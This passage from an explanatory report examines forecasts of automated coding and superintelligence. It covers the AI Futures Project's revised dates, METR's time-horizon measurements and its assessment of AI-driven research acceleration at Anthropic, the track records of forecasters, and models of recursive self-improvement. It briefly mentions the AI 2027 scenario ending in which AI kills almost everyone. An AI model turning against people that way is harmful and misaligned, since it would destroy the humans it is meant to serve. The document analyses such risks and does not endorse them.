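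The forecasters still had to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and they first did this using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures time horizons for coding. The forecasters picked the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would have, then worked out when the trend in time horizons would reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

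So in August 2026 they added two more yardsticks. One is the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If *D* is the doubling time in months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

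*D* × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The inputs to Kokotajlo's calculation are rough. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. With a present uplift of 1.2, the date moves to about May 2029. With his original uplift of 2 but a doubling time of 3.6 months, roughly what the Anthropic surveys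 imply, it moves to November 2027. These changes move the date by only months or a year if the trend holds, so a skeptic would do better to question the assumption of steady doubling than any of the three numbers.

All three measures (time horizons, uplift and revenue) gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same recent improvement in coding models raises all three.

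### From 2029 to 2027

After January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI stood at the end of 2030, the project's dates moved steadily closer. These are the authors' medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

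*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. New measurements from METR led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one. With a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

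The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and another 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo, who works with him on the same model, gave the same chances for arrival by January 2027 and after April 2030.

The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, after METR published findings on the pace of AI research at Anthropic. From those findings, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress at the company to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. All the authors now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving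 before 2029. The authors' probabilities that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 now ranged from 35% to 65%.

They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Anthropic has also published the share of its research tasks that AI performs at different levels of independence, and extrapolating those figures gives late 2027.

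They got the earliest date, February 2027, by running their old model many times and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. Those runs were a small share of the total and unlikely under the model, and if the model is wrong about how research speeds up, they will be wrong in the same way. The authors say they do not know why the model failed. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

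The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace was about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. With the same share but an overall pace of 1.3 times the historical rate, AI's contribution would be a speedup of only about 1.2 times.

Mowshowitz, who usually agrees with the AI Futures Project, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He thinks past measurements are noisy, and when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He also suspected that many people were overreacting to METR's report after failing to respond to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close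 to such a system by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. His forecast is therefore much closer to the AI Futures Project's than either is to that of LEAP's experts.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* gave figures for each stage of its scenario, so its authors could check them against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It scored each measure by pace, where 100% meant that events were on schedule and 50% that they were moving half as fast. Overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. New data raised this estimate to about 75% by July 2026, and in August Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at 70% to 90%.

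The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons measured by METR grew at 104% of the pace implied by the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

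The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that others can check. A score of 65% is respectable for a forecast of 2025, since *AI 2027* was among the fastest scenarios in circulation and was faster than its authors' own median forecasts. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

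By the autumn of 2026, AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on some measures. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. If METR's findings are right, AI was also speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. We can learn a good deal from these results about the forecasters' judgment of technology and business, but nothing about whether AI would kill almost everyone around 2030, as it does in one of the scenario's two endings.

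### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, spent months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their answers to 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI tests, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought the actual results unlikely.

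| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's members individually beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Averaging the participants' forecasts improved accuracy, but there was no good evidence that even the combined forecasts beat that rule.

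Well before the tournament, a 2014 World Economic Forum article by Luke Muehlhauser, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which quantitative trends tended to outperform expert opinion. Muehlhauser doubted that trends could predict when human-level AI would arrive, because it would also need breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. He thought the danger deserved work anyway, because making such systems safe might take decades.

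Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert and superforecaster predicted that the longest coding task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

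In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He judged that superforecasters and the public did worst, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company heads were slightly too optimistic. Developments that company heads expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd says he underestimated AI too. He had predicted that it would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

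Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. LEAP's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, OpenAI seems to have used AI to solve one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

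Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it has had none. So the evidence that people underestimate AI is much stronger for what it can do than for how quickly it changes the rest of the world.

### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have also long overestimated how quickly AI would advance. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good's guess that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was also wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

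AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known claims of this sort. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven cases, and only one had come true. The four that missed were Hinton's forecast, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

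Five cases are very few, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions. But the list fits the pattern in the economic forecasts. Apart from Musk's, the failed predictions were at least partly about people using AI in hospitals, software teams and offices, while the successful one was purely about what a system could do.

Older predictions of AGI give little reason for confidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 of them and, according to Sarma and colleagues, found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They also found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. Today's forecasters could still be wrong, but they are not simply postponing the date each year. The expected wait fell from 42 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 in the AI Impacts surveys,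 and from about 50 years to 7 on Metaculus.

Some new predictions will be impossible to grade. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the forecasts in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

### Why forecasts of extinction stay so far apart

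In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The experts had been less wrong about AI progress, which might seem a reason to trust their higher figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no such connection. Participants who had been more accurate on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. The test was not strong, because only a few dozen questions had answers and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. There are also good reasons to expect a weak connection. Predicting a test score requires judging how fast AI is improving, but predicting extinction also requires judging whether a superintelligent system would turn against people, whether anyone could stop it, and whether it would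 kill everyone, and nobody has a record on those questions.

Waiting will not settle the matter either, since humanity's survival to 2100 would fit both groups' figures.

Forecasters' record on AI progress matters for the part of the forecast about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what LEAP's experts estimated in May and June 2026 for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progressed slowly up to 2030, their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matched or surpassed the best humans across intellectual and physical tasks by 2030, their median estimate was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Someone who concludes from the record that AI is moving faster than the panel expected should therefore lean toward the panel's higher figures, without having to accept anyone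 else's view of the danger.

Some of the difference between experts and superforecasters probably comes from who took part. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study that risk, and so to count as experts on it. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

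The two groups also reason differently. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. Humanity has survived every earlier technology, and they want strong evidence before moving far from that record. Many of the AI experts consider the record nearly irrelevant because nobody has ever built anything more capable than people. Each approach is sensible in some situations, but no one can show which suits this one, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI.

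Months of argument barely changed anyone's mind, even though the organizers paid participants for persuasive explanations. In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants could explain the other side's position, but they disagreed about who had to prove their case. Skeptics thought extinction was the extraordinary claim, while the worried group thought it was extraordinary to expect people to stay in charge of machines much smarter than themselves. Neither group could find a question that would be answered by 2030 and close more than a small part of the gap.

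## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, where an outside evaluator spent much of the autumn of 2026 looking for such a speedup. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and whether it can keep compounding is even less certain. Most of the evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit whose findings led the AI Futures Project to move its dates to 2027. METR tests the models that companies release and has also studied how fast one company improves its models.

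### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In early 2025, the best models completed nearly every task that took a person less than four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

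A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might finish a 27-hour task in a few minutes, and it fails half the time. Its horizon at a higher success rate is much shorter. For example, if a model's odds of success are even at 27 hours and halve whenever a task gets twice as long, they reach four to one, or 80%, only on tasks of about 7 hours.

Horizons have grown quickly, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, according to technology journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder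 tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Another year at that pace would bring the horizon to 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact length, even if few people tried it and some of them failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every model's horizon by the same factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62, but would hardly affect the doubling time. The trend would be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler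 could not test without more of METR's data.

### What the tasks leave out

METR can compute a time horizon only from tasks that a program can grade, and these are also the easiest tasks for AI companies to train models on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. This suits code and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

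METR's November update therefore included some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result bears directly on how soon AI could do that job alone.

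Even in software, passing a test is a lower standard than doing the work well. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. About half of the code that passed the automatic tests was not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work undermines the short timelines. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own work, according to figures they published, with the lengths projected from the same models' benchmark scores. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

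A constant gap of that size would delay the forecasts without refuting them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would lag the projections by a year and a half. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. Four months is a short period, and Naam's projections are not METR's own measurements. But if the difference in growth persists, the trend in time horizons will be a poor guide to when AI can take over research.

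### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

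METR estimates that Anthropic's recent pace on well-specified tasks is double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. When METR tried other reasonable ways to analyze the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

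The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR saw two possible explanations. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may be too low, which would make its later progress look like a bigger change than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure a worse guide to Anthropic's real progress. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the 1.4 estimate deserves about as much attention as the 1.9 estimate.

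Some of the acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once METR includes the models Anthropic has kept for internal use, the trend no longer fits a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe it that way. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

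Companies can also speed up progress by hiring people and buying chips, so faster progress does not prove that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but only for the current pace. It thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

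According to Mowshowitz, the result surprised people who follow this closely, including METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

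Outsiders can evaluate METR's AECI estimate, because METR published most of the reasons to doubt it, but they can't evaluate the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word on both the cause of the acceleration and its likely future.

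METR has earned some trust. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR criticized the small sample in a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, because other evidence had come in. Since METR rejected the report's argument even though it accepted the conclusion, it is probably not just repeating what Anthropic tells it. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so neither trusting METR nor publishing the evidence would necessarily have settled the question.

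Anthropic's earlier statements are evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to look as if it was accelerating because it was about to sell shares to the public. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

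The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

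### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the researchers' pace. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly affect the algorithms. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For the total to reach four while training runs grow at the old rate, algorithms must contribute three units, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

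Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power matter equally, so multiplying either by four doubles the rate of discovery. Labor must then become four to nine times as productive to double or triple that rate with the same chips. She raises this to very roughly ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that they work about 12 times as fast with internal models.

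The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's calculation squares its input, so it magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If overall progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the first part of the calculation gives a researcher speedup of about three. People also judge poorly how much time a tool saves them, which was one of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's earlier survey.

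An estimate based on Anthropic's code output is lower. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies a speedup of somewhat more than two times from coding agents, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Research output grows less than code output because people will write code for less promising ideas once coding becomes easier. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI could not help with the other half, even instant coding would only double what that person gets done.

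### A small model of the feedback

Whether faster research leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. A simple model makes the point. Let *A* be AI ability, measured in effective compute, and let its percentage growth rate be

growth rate of *A* = constant × research effort / *A*^*b*.

The exponent *b* measures how much harder each improvement becomes as AI gets better. Suppose AI does the research and its effort is proportional to *A*, so AI that is twice as able does twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1 − *b*), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b* − 1) times as long as the one before. The following table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

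| *b* | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | Runaway after about 20 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 20 doublings in ten years |
| 1.25 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 9 doublings in ten years |

With *b* at 0.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 6 / (1 − 0.71) months, or about 20. With *b* at 1.25, growth slows from the start, but effective compute would still double nine times in ten years, increasing about 500-fold. So even if the feedback doesn't run away, it can still produce far more capable AI within a decade.

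### What is known about *b*

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a more detailed version of this model and collect the evidence on its parameters. They work with the return to research, which is 1/*b*. If growth in algorithmic efficiency is steady, an economist can estimate *b* by comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast algorithms have improved:

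*b* = log(yearly growth factor of effort) / log(yearly growth factor of efficiency).

AI companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has perhaps tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of how much algorithms improve in a year. For pretraining alone, one study finds 3 times, and another finds 2.5 times for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. For the whole training process, the estimates are 3.5 and 10 times. If effort triples each year, the estimates for the whole process give values for *b* of 0.88 and 0.48, and the pretraining estimates give values from 1 to 2.7. The available data therefore fit both slowing growth and a runaway. The estimates are especially uncertain for models since 2024, because companies no longer publish how much computing power they use.

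The simple model also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to AI ability, which does not seem to be true yet. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speedups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared has been about 9%. In the model above, these figures imply that effort rises by only about 0.6% for each 1% rise in *A*. With *b* near 1, each doubling would then take about 1.3 times as long as the last.

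They published this estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It does not contradict METR's assessment, because Anthropic also keeps adding people and chips, so it can be moving twice as fast as before even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even if the company stopped adding people and chips. They find that the 9% figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will soon reach 15%.

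### Where the simple model breaks down

No real system can reach infinite ability after 20 months, so the result shows only that the model's assumptions must fail before then. The useful question is how capable AI becomes before they fail.

Computing power is the most likely constraint. AI researchers can propose thousands of ideas a day, but finding out which ones work requires training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and similar work. If extra labor can substitute for experiments, for example by choosing them better, the feedback can continue with the same chips. Otherwise, faster researchers will spend longer waiting for computing power. One study that tried to measure how well labor substitutes for computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

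Training each new model can also take months, a delay that the AI Futures Project now includes in its forecasts. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined both obstacles in 2025 for Forethought, a research organization. They concluded that these would slow progress but might not stop a runaway acceleration, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. That is plausible as long as companies use the freed computing power to finish this work faster, but they have often used it to train larger models instead.

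AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency would only double. Some algorithms also have a fixed limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can never become more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining steps.

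They also separate the abilities that help with AI research from the abilities that matter elsewhere. A company could see runaway progress in AI research abilities without much change in the others. Superintelligence, as defined at the start, has to exceed people at almost every intellectual task, so runaway progress confined to code and algorithms would not be enough to reach it.

### Patel's argument

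In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks this would compress so much progress into one year that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

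Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved the problem without being able to do either.

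He then argues that the missing abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and often value a proof mainly for its ideas. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and will use a method that nobody can explain. They would benefit greatly from a system that tirelessly combines known ideas and tests the results. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many of its ideas were already available, and a researcher friend of his believes that someone could have combined them two years earlier.

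Patel also cites changes in how the companies work. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures measure how much people rely on AI, not how much better the research gets. Spending can rise sevenfold because the agents are useful or because a company tells its staff to try them on everything.

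The analogy with mathematics is good evidence that AI can go from weak to superhuman within a few years in a field with checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress in AI research, because checking a proof takes very little time or computing power, while checking a training method can take weeks on thousands of chips.

### Does AI research have checkable measures of success?

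On November 24, Patel (2026) answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Cindy Wu, argued that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that reflects what people really want and that a system cannot game. She considers this most of the work of building AGI and argued that Patel had skipped it.

He replied that good measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They could also test how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel added that improvements in learning methods tend to apply broadly. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and later found it could also generate images.

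Patel is right about pretraining, where researchers have used a single number to guide much of the field's progress. His other examples might show that a system has become more intelligent, but they give little help in deciding which of many small changes to keep. METR's experiment also supports Wu, since its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. On present evidence, people still have to choose the targets. That would not prevent a large speedup, because a few people can set targets for many AIs doing research, but it makes full automation within months less likely.

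### Does better data need human experts?

Wu also doubted that AI could produce the data it needs. Patel agrees that data matters and paid for a study of the question, which used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 worth of computing. For the study, Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do both without knowing medicine or law, so Patel infers that AI systems doing research could too.

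The study covers only pretraining. Companies do pay experts when they later train their models on specific jobs. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires specialists to build practice tasks, which AI companies buy by the thousands. For a task about a cross-border corporate buyout, for instance, an expert would put together the documents and spreadsheets and write the criteria for success. The author thinks AI agents are speeding up this work too, partly by interviewing the experts.

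So Patel's reply works for the step from today's models to AI that is excellent at AI research, because the companies employ plenty of people who know that field. It works less well for the next step, to AI that outperforms experts in every field by 2030. For that step, his argument depends on the automated researchers discovering a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, and with much less expert help. They might, but neither his study nor METR's measurements show that they are close to doing so.

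### Do workers see such gains?

A reader named Jim, who uses AI every day at work, told Patel that he was not seeing anything like this. Patel largely agreed with him about the present. He has argued for a year and a half that AI is less useful because it can't learn on the job, and he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he expects that once AI becomes very good at the narrow work of AI research, automated researchers will make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Systems that much better would be useful to Jim.

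Jim's experience is common. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is strong evidence that current AI can't do most jobs, but Patel doesn't claim that it can. The survey is weak evidence about AI companies, because their staff use unreleased models and far more computing power than other people do.

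Studies of programmers fall between the two. Another reason METR's trial with software developers probably understated the gains is that participants tended to leave out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most (METR, 2026). In a later METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

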